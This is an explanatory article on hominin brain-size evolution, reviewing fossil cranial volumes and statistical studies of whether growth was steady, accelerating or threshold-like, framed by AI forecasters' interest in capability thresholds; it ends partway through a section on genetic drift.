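# Human brain evolution and whether it shows a threshold for general intelligence

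## What is the question, and what does a reader need to know first?

Human brain evolution turned the brain of an African ape into that of *Homo sapiens* over about seven million years. Biologists call every species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees a hominin (older texts often say "hominid"). The earliest hominins had brains slightly smaller than those of chimpanzees today. Living people, the only surviving hominins, have brains more than three times that size. Researchers agree on these facts but disagree about the pace of the change and whether there was a threshold for general intelligence. General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems in almost any field, not just the few that an animal's way of life has adapted it to.

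The comparison with chimpanzees makes the question hard. Both species have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, points out that humans have no extra engineering module that would explain why only they have gone to the moon. *Cerebral torque is human specific and unrelated to brain size* compared MRI scans of 91 people and 78 chimpanzees and found two main differences. Human brains are larger, with more of the extra growth in length and height than in width. They also have a slight twist, so that the right side protrudes at the front and the left side at the back. Neither difference seems to explain why humans can do physics or law.

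But the enlargement was uneven. According to *Morphological and anatomical variations in subcortical anatomy between humans and chimpanzees*, the whole human brain has 3.71 times the volume of the chimpanzee's, but the thalamus, a relay station, has only about twice the volume, and the globus pallidus, which helps to regulate movement, about one and a half times. A human brain is therefore not simply a scaled-up chimpanzee brain. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) guessed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the gap in ability comes mostly from better cognitive algorithms (the brain's procedures for handling information). He argued that if quadrupling the size of an early hominin's brain had been enough, evolution would have produced humans much sooner.

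AI forecasters became interested in human brain evolution because it is the only known case of ape-level ability developing into human-level ability, and the visible physical change was modest. If making much the same organ three or four times larger could improve ability that much, then enlarging an AI system by a similar factor, which takes developers a few years at most, might produce a similar improvement.

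### A short timeline

Brains do not fossilise, so researchers usually estimate brain size from endocranial volume, the volume of the inside of the skull in cubic centimetres (cc, the same as millilitres). They measure it by sinking a cast of the braincase in water or by extracting the cavity digitally from a CT scan. The two methods can give different results. One skull from Java measured 870 cc in water and 959 cc on the scan. That example and all the volumes in the table come from the survey *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Hervé, 2023).

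| Species | Approximate dates | Mean volume (cc) | Skulls | Multiple of chimpanzee mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | today | 405 | – | 1.0 |
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years ago | 360–370 | 1 | 0.9 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 4 | 1.1 |
| *Homo habilis* (early *Homo*) | just over 2 to 1.5 million | 609 | 6 | 1.5 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million to 110,000 | 959 | 15 | 2.4 |
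| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000 (perhaps earlier) to 40,000 | 1,415 | 25 | 3.5 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Upper Palaeolithic | 50,000–12,000 | 1,499 | 29 | 3.7 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | today | 1,330 | over 500 | 3.3 |

The Upper Palaeolithic is the archaeological period in Europe and western Asia known for blades, ornaments and figurative art. *Homo sapiens* is older, and fossils of the species from Ethiopia are about 230,000 years old.

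The table has no row for the split from chimpanzees because nobody has a skull of the common ancestor. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* uses DNA to date the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. The *Sahelanthropus* skull is older, at about 7 million years, so either the genetic estimate is somewhat too young or the skull does not belong to the human side. This makes the start of the curve uncertain.

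Brain size changed very little for a long time after the split. Adult skulls of *Australopithecus africanus*, a southern African relative of *afarensis*, range from 391 to 568 cc. Chimpanzees range from 307 to 461 cc and gorillas from 372 to 623 cc, according to *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers of southern African hominin diversity*, so brain volume alone would not distinguish these upright walkers from apes. *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* (Amano, Tanabe and Ogihara, 2025) dates the start of substantial expansion to about 2 to 2.5 million years ago, when the genus *Homo* appeared.

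The table has two weaknesses. Several hominin species often lived at the same time, so its order is not a line of descent. Neanderthals, for instance, were cousins of *Homo sapiens* rather than a stage on the way to it. The table also leaves out body size. Larger animals tend to have larger brains, so many researchers prefer relative brain size, which is brain size after allowing for body size, and they call its increase encephalization. But calculating relative brain size requires a body weight, and most fossil skulls are found without a usable skeleton. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) concludes that relative brain size grew within species and grew faster in the later ones, but 184 of the 285 skulls of known volume in its data had no matching body weight.

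### Three shapes for the curve

Arguments about the pace of human evolution usually come down to one of three curves.

Growth is linear if a quantity rises by the same amount in each equal period of time, for example by 150 cc every million years.

Growth is accelerating if the amount added in each equal period keeps getting larger. A brain that grew by 20 percent every million years would add more cubic centimetres each time, because it would start from a larger size, but the percentage would stay the same. On a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage changes take up equal distances, that growth is a straight line. Anyone who says brain growth is accelerating therefore has to specify whether they are measuring it in cubic centimetres or percentages.

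A threshold curve stays nearly flat up to some point, then rises steeply. It differs from simple acceleration in that the change is concentrated around one value or moment.

A rough calculation from the table rules out growth in a straight line. The table gives 365 cc for *Sahelanthropus* 7 million years ago, 446 cc for *Australopithecus afarensis* 3.5 million years ago, and 1,499 cc for the people of the Upper Palaeolithic, which is practically the present on this timescale. The first half of the period added 81 cc, or about 23 cc per million years, and the second half added 1,053 cc, or about 300 cc per million years. In percentage terms, the rate rose from roughly 6 to roughly 41 percent per million years, so growth sped up by either measure. The *Sahelanthropus* figure comes from a single reconstructed skull, but no plausible correction to it would close a gap this large. However, three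 points are too few to distinguish a steady acceleration from a single change of slope between two straight lines.

Researchers also cannot always tell acceleration from a leap. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (Weber, 2023) gives the example of information technology, which advanced in small steps over the last hundred years. An archaeologist 40,000 years from now would see only a sudden giant leap, because the surviving evidence would be too coarse to show the steps. The same problem must affect anyone today who studies the Pleistocene (about 2.6 million to 12,000 years ago) from a few hundred skulls.

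### A break in the trend is not a threshold effect

The word "threshold" has two meanings in this debate, and most of the dispute turns on mixing them up.

A break in the trend is a sudden change in the growth of the underlying trait. If brains had grown by 20 cc per million years and then gained 300 cc in a few thousand years, that would be a break. AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, measures such breaks in technology by how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same improvement. On that measure, the jump of 300 cc would equal fifteen million years of growth.

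A threshold effect occurs when a smooth change in an underlying trait produces a sharp change in outcomes. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, some of which split more atoms. If each neutron leads on average to 0.99 neutrons in the next generation, a million neutrons dwindle to about 43 after a thousand generations. If adding a little uranium raises the average to 1.01, the million grow to about 21 billion in the same number of generations. The physics of a single collision is the same in both cases, but a two percent increase in the average turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows exponentially.

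The distinction is easy to put in symbols. Let *x* be the trait, such as brain size, and let *y* = *f*(*x*) be the outcome, such as the ability to solve problems. The speed at which the outcome changes is then

d*y*/d*t* = *f* ′(*x*) × d*x*/d*t*,

that is, the extra outcome that each further unit of the trait brings, multiplied by the speed at which the trait is growing. A leap in *y* can come from a spurt in the second factor, which is a break in the trend, or from a steep stretch in the first, which is a threshold effect.

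Whether the skulls show smooth growth or jumps therefore doesn't settle whether there was a threshold effect. *If Anyone Builds It* grants that the brains of human ancestors got bigger and better in small steps, and still argues for a threshold. Tattersall and colleagues see long standstills in the fossils, with jumps in brain volume when new species arrived, but they do not think any of those jumps produced the modern mind. They attribute it to symbolic thought, which in their view appeared around 100,000 years ago in people whose brains were already large. Average brain size has since gone down.

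### From skulls to the power of a species

Cranial volume matters here because of a three-step inference: larger skulls meant more intelligent individuals, more intelligent individuals built richer cultures, and richer cultures gave the species its power. Each of these relationships can be nonlinear, so steady growth in skull size may have produced explosive growth in power, or very little.

Brain volume is only loosely linked to individual cognition. A cast of the inside of a skull does not show how densely the neurons were packed or the relative size of most brain regions, and a change in wiring could affect cognition a great deal without changing the volume. In the last two rows of the table, mean volume falls by about a ninth, from 1,499 cc in the Upper Palaeolithic to 1,330 cc today. Some anthropologists doubt that the drop is real, and those who accept it do not conclude that intelligence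 fell by the same proportion.

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent alone. A group that forgets techniques as fast as it invents them will not accumulate them, however clever its members are. If teaching or language improves just enough that the group gains techniques faster than it loses them, its stock begins to grow, much as neutrons multiply in a chain reaction once the multiplication factor exceeds one. A threshold effect could therefore arise in culture without any unusual change in the individual brain. The idea is hard to test because, as Weber observes, there is no scale for cultural complexity. Nobody can say how many units more complex an ivory figurine is than a hand axe.

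The final link, from culture to power, has changed the most in recent times. Farming, cities and industry all belong to roughly the last 12,000 years, so what humans can do as a species rose most steeply while brain size was certainly not growing, but flat or falling. AI Impacts asks whether humans owe their success to far better individual minds or to far better group intelligence, through innovations such as language. It also suggests that early humans may not have been so far ahead of their predecessors when measured by what natural selection favoured, which was short-term physical and social success rather than the things people now admire about their species.

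Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and most authorities think that stone tools made the brain's later growth possible by improving the diet. If so, culture was partly a cause of larger brains as well as a result of them.

### Keith's cerebral Rubicon

The idea of a threshold is much older than the interest in AI. In 1948 the British anatomist Arthur Keith proposed a "cerebral Rubicon", named after the river that Julius Caesar crossed with no way back. Keith classed fossils with a brain volume above 750 cc as human and those below it as apes. Wood and Collard (1999) explain in *Is Homo Defined by Culture?* that he chose a figure midway between the largest gorilla volume he had, 650 cc, and the smallest human one, 855 cc. He used no fossils or observations of behaviour to set it, so the figure marks the middle of a gap between living species and is not evidence that the mind changed at 750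 cc.

For a while, the line separated the skulls of *Homo erectus* from Java and China, which all lay above it, from those of the small-brained hominins of southern Africa, which lay below. Anthropologists of the period had a second test of humanity, toolmaking, which gave Kenneth Oakley's book *Man the Toolmaker* (1949) its title. They expected both tests to identify the same hominins as human.

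In 1959 Mary Leakey found a heavy-jawed skull among stone tools at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania. Her husband, Louis Leakey, named it *Zinjanthropus* and described it as the oldest known toolmaker. Its species, now usually called *Paranthropus boisei*, had an average braincase volume of about 508 cc. Remains of a second hominin were then found with the same kind of tools at three other sites in the gorge. In *A new species of the genus Homo from Olduvai gorge*, Leakey, Tobias and Napier (1964) named it *Homo habilis*, "handy man". They thought it was probably the more advanced toolmaker of the two, and suggested that *Zinjanthropus* had been an intruder on a *Homo habilis* living site, or a victim. But two of the original *Homo habilis* braincases held only about 650 and 687 cc, so to include the species in *Homo*, they lowered the minimum for the genus to 600 cc. The smallest skulls that researchers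 now assign to *Homo habilis* fall below even that limit.

Later finds gave stronger evidence that toolmaking began without an increase in brain size. The oldest known stone tools date from about 3.3 million years ago, hundreds of thousands of years before any sign of brain expansion. *Australopithecus garhi*, which lived 2.5 million years ago and which researchers associate with early cut-marked bones, had a brain of 450 cc, about the same as that of the much earlier *afarensis*. Tattersall and colleagues call toolmaking arguably the most consequential cognitive innovation in human evolution, yet they find no accompanying increase in brain size among the australopiths (*Australopithecus* and its close relatives). Wood and Collard add that stone tools were never a good measure of culture; they merely last longer than wooden ones. The toolmakers of Olduvai and their predecessors thus rule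 out a threshold at 750 cc for making stone tools, but there could still be a threshold for something else, such as language or cumulative culture, or one that depended more on the brain's organisation than on its size.

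## Did hominin brains grow steadily, ever faster, or in jumps?

Statistical studies of fossil skulls mostly agree about the early pattern of brain growth. *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues, 2021) reports that hominin brains stayed at about 450 cc from 3.5 to 2 million years ago, then began growing much faster. Weber finds the same plateau in 193 fossils. He adds that *Paranthropus*, a heavy-jawed side branch, remained at this plateau, with brains still around 500 cc about 1.4 million years ago, long after *Homo* brains had begun to grow.

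Researchers disagree about how brains grew in *Homo* after that. In the gradualist account, brains enlarged a little at a time within each species. Under punctuated equilibrium, brain size stayed much the same for as long as a species existed, and growth came in short bursts, usually when a new species split off.

### Growth within species and growth between them

The average brain size of all hominins alive at one time can rise in three ways. Existing species can evolve larger brains, a new species can appear with a brain above the average, or a small-brained species can die out. Suppose two species have brains of 500 and 900 cc, so that the average is 700 cc. If the smaller-brained species dies out, the average jumps to 900 cc, although neither species has evolved a larger brain.

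Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, separated these contributions for skulls between 3.2 and 0.5 million years old. They sorted the skulls into periods of 300,000 years. Where a lineage (a line of ancestors and descendants) had skulls in two neighbouring periods, they counted the change in its average brain volume as growth within lineages. They attributed the rest to lineages that appeared or disappeared. Growth within lineages made up 88 percent of the increase under a classification that recognises few species, and 64 percent under one that recognises many. The second figure is bound to be lower, because dividing the same skulls into more species reclassifies some of the growth within a species as the replacement of one species by another.

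Turnover mattered most about 2 million years ago, when larger-brained *Homo* appeared and the small-brained hominins of southern Africa were disappearing, and about 1.4 million years ago, when eastern African *Paranthropus* disappeared. These dates depend on skulls complete enough to measure, so a single new find could change them.

Püschel and colleagues asked a similar question about relative brain size, for 21 species and the whole seven million years. Their model splits both time and body weight into a part that differs between species and a part that differs within them. In simplified form it is

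log *V* = *a* + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂(*t* − *T*) + *c*₁*M* + *c*₂(*m* − *M*) + ancestry,

where *V* is the volume of one skull, *t* its date (counted forwards) and *m* the body weight that goes with it, while *T* and *M* are the average date and weight for its species. If *b*₁ is positive, later species had larger brains than earlier species of the same weight. If *b*₂ is positive, the later members of a species had larger brains than its earlier members. The last term allows for the resemblance between close relatives, and in the main version of the model each species also has its own value of *b*₂.

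Two of the four effects were statistically significant. Within species, later skulls were larger, and heavier species had larger brains than lighter ones. Once the model accounted for weight and ancestry, later species did not have larger brains than earlier ones. Püschel and colleagues conclude that brains grew within each species, and that a new species started with roughly the brain size its ancestor had reached because its body was larger too. They also counted the splits in the family tree leading to each species. If brains had jumped whenever species divided, species with more splits behind them should have had larger brains, but the count made no significant difference. In the University of Oxford's *Study shows brains grew faster as humans evolved*, Chris Venditti, one of the team, compared the process to updating the software within each species rather than buying a newer computer.

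Many skulls have only approximate dates, and experts disagree about which species some of them belong to. To account for this, the team built 1,000 versions of the data and analyzed them with 1,000 possible family trees. Each version drew dates at random from the possible range and assigned each disputed skull at random to one of the proposed species. The team accepted an effect only if it was significant in at least 95 percent of the runs. The results barely changed when they tried other assumptions, such as merging *Homo habilis* with the similar *Homo rudolfensis* or leaving out *Sahelanthropus*.

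The growth within species is better supported than the lack of a trend between them. Du's team studied absolute brain volume and Püschel's studied relative brain size, and both found that most of the growth happened within species. The lack of a trend between species is less certain because ancestry scores 0.95 out of a possible 1 on the measure Püschel's team used. Ancestry therefore accounts for most of the differences between species, which leaves little for a time trend across 21 related species to explain, even if there was one.

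### The case for pulses

In *Hominin cognitive evolution*, Shultz, Nelson and Dunbar (2012) found both jumps in brain size, about 1.8 million, 1 million and 100,000 years ago, and gradual growth within *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. Scientific American's *Rambling Road to Humanity* describes an older interpretation, in which brain size stayed the same from 1.8 million to about 600,000 years ago and then grew very fast until 150,000 years ago.

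The skull from Bodo in Ethiopia, about 600,000 years old, is the main evidence for that later jump. *An economic model and evidence of the evolution of human intelligence* puts its volume at around 1,250 cc. The largest *Homo erectus* skull in the same comparison holds about 1,070 cc, and *Homo erectus* skulls from the last million years average about 883 cc. Eight skulls from around 430,000 years ago average 1,275 cc. This does look like a step, but skulls of similar age could differ just as widely. Lee and Wolpoff (2003), in *The pattern of evolution in Pleistocene human brain size*, list three Chinese skulls from roughly the time of Bodo with only 1,000 to 1,100 cc. They also list two skulls from Olduvai Gorge of which the older is larger, with 1,067 cc at 1.2 million years ago and 727 cc at 900,000 years ago. A larger-brained species may have arisen alongside *Homo erectus*, or hominins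 of the period may have varied a great deal.

To test directly for pulses, Lee and Wolpoff sorted 94 skulls of *Homo* from between 1.8 million and 50,000 years ago into 17 periods. For each of the 16 intervals between successive periods, they picked one skull at random from each of the two periods and divided the difference in log volume by the time between them. They did this 500 times per interval, which gave 8,000 rates of change. If standstills had alternated with bursts, the rates should have formed one cluster around zero and another around a higher value. They formed a single cluster, centred above zero. In a second test, Lee and Wolpoff split the series at twelve dates, and the average rate after the split always lay within the middle half of the rates before it. They concluded that one process could explain the whole span. This contradicted Wolpoff's earlier reading of a smaller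 sample as a standstill followed by growth.

The test would miss a good deal, though, because rates from random pairs of skulls mostly reflect differences between individuals. The skulls in the list from about 50,000 years ago range from 1,260 to 1,740 cc. Such variation could easily make two clusters of rates look like one.

Du and colleagues compared six models of the overall trend: steady growth, a random walk (in which rises and falls are equally likely), a flat line, and three that start flat and then switch to a higher flat line, a random walk or growth. Steady growth fitted by far the best. But none of the six combined gradual growth with several jumps, the pattern Shultz and colleagues had reported. Steady growth also fitted better than a flat stretch followed by growth, although DeSilva and Weber both see a flat stretch before 2 million years ago. One reason may be that grouping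 the skulls into 200,000-year periods left at most fourteen data points, and the scoring method penalises models with extra parameters.

*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) offers the best explanation of why these studies disagree. Gingerich pooled the skulls from fourteen earlier studies, including those of Shultz, Lee and Wolpoff, and Du, into one series of 233, and used the median published volume and date for each skull. He analysed this series several times with periods of different lengths. In the table, "random" means that he could not distinguish the change from a random walk.

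| Length of each period | 3.2–2.0 million years ago | 2.0–1.5 million | 1.5–0.7 million | 700,000–10,000 years ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 years | flat | random | flat | random |
| 100,000 years | flat | growth | flat | growth |
| 200,000 years | random | growth | random | growth |

Fitting a single straight line to the logarithms of all the volumes instead gives steady growth of about 52 percent per million years. The record looks like standstill or noise over short periods and like a trend over long ones. Gingerich prefers 100,000 years because the fossil dates are accurate to about that much. His four phases appear at most time scales, though their edges are blurred, so brains probably did grow faster in some periods than in others.

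The fast spells were not sudden, however. The first lasted about half a million years and the second about 700,000, or 20,000 and 28,000 generations of 25 years each. Du and colleagues suspect that there were shorter bursts within them, because the growth they measured within lineages was slower than steady selection should produce, but the fossil dates are too coarse to show such bursts.

### Whether growth sped up in later species

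Püschel and colleagues also report that growth accelerated. In their model, the brains of *Australopithecus africanus* hardly grew while the species existed, while those of *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens* grew faster. The correlation between how recent a species is and how fast its brain grew is 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It rises to 0.9 without the Neanderthals, whose brains grew fastest. Their published plot shows only the eight species with more than ten skulls each, so one or two unusual species could change the trend.

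The formal test of acceleration lets the growth rate within species rise with the average date of the species, but it no longer gives each species its own rate. It scores −888 on the deviance information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises complexity, against −939 for the main model. Lower scores are better, and a gap of about 50 is large. It indicates that growth rates differed between species in ways that date alone doesn't capture. Without separate rates, the test also treats every skull as independent evidence of acceleration, although it is really comparing a small number of species, so the result looks more certain than it should.

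Part of the pattern could also come from how long each species lasted. Evolution looks faster when measured over short spans, because increases and decreases have less time to cancel out. Gingerich estimates that hominin brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, but the net change over 3.2 million years averages 0.00011 standard deviations per generation, more than a thousand times less. *Homo erectus* lasted well over a million years, and Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* only a few hundred thousand. Even if the process had been the same in all three, the two later species would tend to show steeper slopes.

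The studies conflict most over *Homo sapiens*, for which Püschel finds a rising slope. *Human brains have shrunk* (2023), a later paper from DeSilva's group, finds no trend in the species' brain volume from 300,000 years ago to the end of the Ice Age. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, disagree with that group about almost everything else but also find no trend over the last 300,000 years. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs and survival*, reports on another study in which growth slowed about 300,000 years ago. Püschel's result may be partly due to the method, since models of this type pull each species' slope towards the average for all the species. If the other studies are right, the acceleration did not continue in *Homo sapiens*.

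### What body size does to the result

Body weight is another difficulty. For the 184 skulls without a weight of their own, Püschel and colleagues drew one at random from the known range for the species. For species with at least 20 specimens, they matched the draw to the skull's period and region. Because these random weights are unrelated to the particular skulls, the procedure weakens any link between weight and brain size within a species. The team found no such link, which is still plausible because the link is also weak in living monkeys, apes and people. The larger worry is that later members of a species may have been heavier than earlier ones. The random weights would partly hide this, and the model would then count brain growth that accompanied body growth as an increase in relative brain size.

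*Competing models of hominin body size evolution* (Gardner, Püschel and colleagues, 2026) makes that worry more concrete. It applies the same kind of model to the body weights of 386 specimens from 21 species, and finds strong evidence that bodies became markedly heavier in *Homo* after *Homo habilis* and moderate evidence of a general increase over time. Some of the growth in brain volume therefore came with larger bodies, especially in the first fast spell. *Long-term patterns of body mass and stature evolution within the hominin lineage* (Will, Pablos and Stock, 2017) adds that consistently heavy bodies became established only about 500,000 to 400,000 years ago, within Gingerich's second fast spell. Neither finding overturns the growth in relative brain size, but bodies grew at about the times when brains were growing fastest, which is when the missing weights would matter most.

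Relative brain size also depends on an assumption about how brain size scales with body size. In Püschel's model, this relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Three members of his team, Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), have since shown in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, using 4,679 animal species, that the relationship is curved. In heavier animals, the same percentage increase in body weight brings a smaller percentage increase in brain size. The hominins in the data weighed roughly 30 to 80 kilograms, and the curve should make little difference over so narrow a range.

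### Accelerating in cubic centimetres, slowing in percentages

Even with perfect data, the answer would depend on the scale. For example, we can compare brain sizes of 450 cc for 3 million years ago, 850 cc for 1.6 million and 1,400 cc for 100,000 years ago. The first figure is DeSilva's average. The other two are close to averages from Lee and Wolpoff's list: 852 cc for its three skulls from 1.6 to 1.5 million years ago, and 1,418 cc for its sixteen from about 100,000 years ago, some of them Neanderthals.

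| Interval | Growth | cc per million years | Log units per million years | Percent per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 1.6 million years ago | 450 to 850 cc | 286 | 0.45 | 58 |
| 1.6 million to 100,000 years ago | 850 to 1,400 cc | 367 | 0.33 | 39 |

The rate in log units is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two volumes, divided by the time between them. For the first interval, ln(850/450) is 0.636, and dividing by 1.4 million years gives 0.45 per million years. Growth sped up by more than a quarter in cubic centimetres but slowed by more than a quarter in proportional terms.

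Lee and Wolpoff's skull volumes seem to curve upward when plotted in cubic centimetres against time. On a logarithmic scale they seem to follow a straight line, so the percentage growth rate looks constant. Du and Gingerich both prefer logarithms because, they argue, a doubling from 400 to 800 cc means more biologically than a rise from 1,000 to 1,400 cc. That is a reasonable convention for biologists, but it doesn't establish which scale problem-solving ability follows.

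The starting date matters as much as the scale. The first interval in the table includes about a million years in which brains barely grew, which lowers its rate. DeSilva and colleagues instead estimated the dates at which growth changed, by fitting a line that could bend at several points to the logarithms of 981 skull volumes from the last ten million years. The sample includes a few extinct apes and hundreds of recent people. Brains grew by about 7 percent per million years until 2.1 million years ago, by about 124 percent per million years from then until 1.5 million years ago, and by about 55 percent per million years after that. Starting from 450 cc 2.1 million years ago, these rates give about 740 cc 1.5 million years ago and about 1,410 cc some 3,000 years ago. Brains therefore gained about 470 cc per million years between the first two of those dates and about 450 cc per million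 years afterwards. On these figures, growth after 2.1 million years ago did not speed up overall, even in cubic centimetres.

The increase in speed about 2 million years ago holds on either scale. Any later acceleration has much less support. DeSilva's slowdown is hard to reconcile with Püschel's steepening slopes, since both teams used logarithms. Body size may explain part of the difference. If the fast growth after 2.1 million years ago came partly from larger bodies, then relative brain size rose less at that stage than absolute size did, and more of the growth in relative size came later.

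### *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi*

Two species do not fit the pattern. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores about 100,000 to 50,000 years ago. It stood about a metre tall and had a brain of around 430 cc, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, yet it made sophisticated tools. *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had a brain of 465 to 610 cc and lived at the same time as Neanderthals and perhaps the first *Homo sapiens*. Brains of that size had been normal more than two million years earlier.

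Researchers have dealt with these species in different ways. Lee and Wolpoff wrote before either had been described, and the period Du studied ends before *Homo floresiensis* lived. Gingerich plots both but leaves them out of his calculations because he is tracing the broad lineage that led to modern humans. DeSilva and colleagues ran their analysis with and without them. Adding four small skulls to 981 reduced the share of variation that the fitted line explains from 79 to 74 percent. It also moved the two early bends closer together until they overlapped, at about 2 million years ago. The slowdown 1.5 million years ago is therefore less secure than the speed-up before it. Püschel and colleagues kept both species, tested whether they followed a different pattern from the rest, and found no substantial change in their results.

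A study of how the human brain reached its present size can legitimately leave out the two species. Leaving them out is misleading in a study of how hominin brains tend to evolve, because a series made up of a large-brained species' ancestors and their close relatives is bound to go up. The ancestors of *Homo floresiensis* either never evolved larger brains or evolved them and then lost them. Either way, a member of the genus *Homo* survived with an ape-sized brain while other members had brains three times as large, so whatever favoured larger brains did not do so everywhere.

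### Neanderthals

Neanderthals are an exception of the opposite kind, because their brains grew as large as those of *Homo sapiens*. *Human brains have shrunk* gives an average of 1,459 cc for 14 Neanderthals from the last 115,000 years of the Ice Age and 1,458 cc for 136 Ice Age *Homo sapiens*. In other samples, one group or the other has the larger average. Tattersall cites an average of 1,567 cc for ten later Neanderthals, above the Upper Palaeolithic average of 1,499 cc, although the two groups' ranges overlap almost entirely. Early Neanderthals had smaller brains, so much of the growth took place within their own lineage, when *Homo sapiens* was already a separate species.

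Two populations on different continents therefore reached about the same brain size separately, so growth on this scale cannot have depended on something peculiar to the ancestors of living people. Brain volume also does not explain why only one of the two survived. Crossing some threshold of brain size cannot have been enough to dominate the planet, because Neanderthals would have crossed it too. *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered* (2026) estimates that, to the extent that anatomy indicates ability at all, the anatomical differences would produce a cognitive gap of at most 0.14 standard deviations, or about two IQ points.

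### Whether human brains have recently shrunk

DeSilva and colleagues also found a third change in the trend, estimating that human brains began to shrink only about 3,000 years ago, roughly fifty times as fast as they had ever grown. They suggested that people in large societies could rely on knowledge held by others, and so needed only a smaller brain that used less energy.

Villmoare and Grabowski objected that, of the 987 specimens they counted, 578 came from two collections and were all dated to 100 years ago. Only 23 fell between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, the period that mattered most, and they came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China. When Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the skulls of *Homo sapiens* in steps of 100 years, so that the huge recent sample counted no more than any other, they found no bend and no decline. They also ran a standard significance test on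 the original data, which DeSilva's team had not reported doing, and found that the bend at 3,000 years was not statistically significant.

In *Human brains have shrunk*, DeSilva's group replied that averaging in 100-year steps has the opposite fault, since one unusual skull from a century with few skulls can count as much as hundreds from another century. They dropped one of the two large collections, added skulls from the period with few skulls and removed a few errors, including four juvenile Neanderthals. Ice Age *Homo sapiens* averaged 1,458 cc, compared with 1,304 cc for recent people in their own sample and 1,349 cc in an older survey of 5,288 skulls from 122 populations. They also cited earlier research on more than 14,000 skulls that found a loss of 100 to 150 cc since the Ice Age. Smaller bodies would account for only about 22 cc of that loss.

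The reply gives good evidence that brains today are smaller on average than those of the Ice Age, by about a tenth, but much weaker evidence for when they shrank. DeSilva's group compared skulls from before and after 3,000 years ago and found a highly significant difference, but almost any dividing date in the last 10,000 years would have given one, because most of the later skulls would still have been recent.

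## Does faster growth mean stronger selection?

Püschel and colleagues infer from the different slopes of different species that selection for larger brains varied in intensity, rather than acting on all hominins as one weak and constant pressure. But a slope on a plot of skulls against time shows only how fast brains changed. Animal breeders separate the change from the selection behind it with the breeder's equation:

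*R* = *h*² × *S*.

The response *R* is the change in a population's average from one generation to the next. The selection differential *S* is the average of the parents, weighted by their number of offspring, minus the average of the whole population. Heritability, *h*², is the share of a trait's variation in the population that is due to genetic differences. If brains average 1,000 cc, the parents average 1,002 cc and heritability is 0.5, the next generation will average 1,001 cc.

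Several changes could double the response. Large brains might bring twice the reproductive advantage. Heritability might double while selection stayed the same, for example because interbreeding with another population brought in new gene variants. Large brains might come to need less energy, so that fewer large-brained children starved, even though intelligence was no more useful than before. Or selection might favour another trait that the same genes influence, such as a larger body, and brains would grow with it. Skull volumes alone don't show which of these changes happened, and only the first would mean that intelligence had become more valuable.

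### How strong selection had to be

Suppose that brains tripled from 450 to 1,350 cc in 2.9 million years, which is 116,000 generations of 25 years. Gingerich takes the standard deviation of brain size among living people as 10 percent of the average, or 0.10 on a scale of natural logarithms. Since ln 3 is 1.10, a tripling is a change of 11 standard deviations, and

11 / 116,000 ≈ 0.0001 standard deviations per generation.

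In a population with an average brain of 1,000 cc, that is a gain of 0.01 cc per generation. With a heritability of 0.5, the parents' brains would have had to be, on average, 0.02 cc larger than the population average. That would have happened if, out of every 20,000 people, the one with the smallest brain had no children and everyone else had the same number.

Periods of fast brain growth needed hardly any more selection than slow ones. In the speed-up that DeSilva's group dates to about 2.1 million years ago, the rate rose from 0.00002 to 0.0002 standard deviations per generation. Growth became roughly twelve times as fast, but selection could still have been too weak for any field biologist to notice.

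An average this small rules out strong selection that always pushed in the same direction. Gingerich estimates that the typical change from one generation to the next was 0.15 standard deviations, almost exactly the median in field studies of living species. If every change had been an increase of that size, brains would have tripled in 73 generations, or less than 2,000 years. Selection must have been either extremely weak, or stronger but with effects that mostly cancelled out.

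Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, express the same contrast in terms of reproductive success. They estimate that, over a single generation, a brain 1 percent larger would have had to lead to about 1.67 percent more offspring. The comparable average for body size and similar traits in wild populations is about 0.3 percent. Over 40,000 generations, their estimate falls to 0.01 percent. It should probably be nearer 0.001 percent, because dividing Gingerich's long-term rate by their figure for genetic variation gives 0.0012 percent. The single-generation estimate overstates upward selection because it counts decreases in brain size as well as increases. Roseman and Auerbach conclude that human brain growth needed no extraordinary selection over either timescale.

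### Could it have been chance?

With selection this weak, brains might have grown by genetic drift, the random change that occurs because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. Roseman and Auerbach checked this with a test that the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande devised. If many identical populations drift without selection, their averages spread out, and the variance of those averages is

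*σ*² = *e* × *t* / *N*,

where *e* is the genetic variation in the trait (in proportion to its average), *t* is the number of generations and *N* is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals who breed. Small populations drift further because chance matters more in them.

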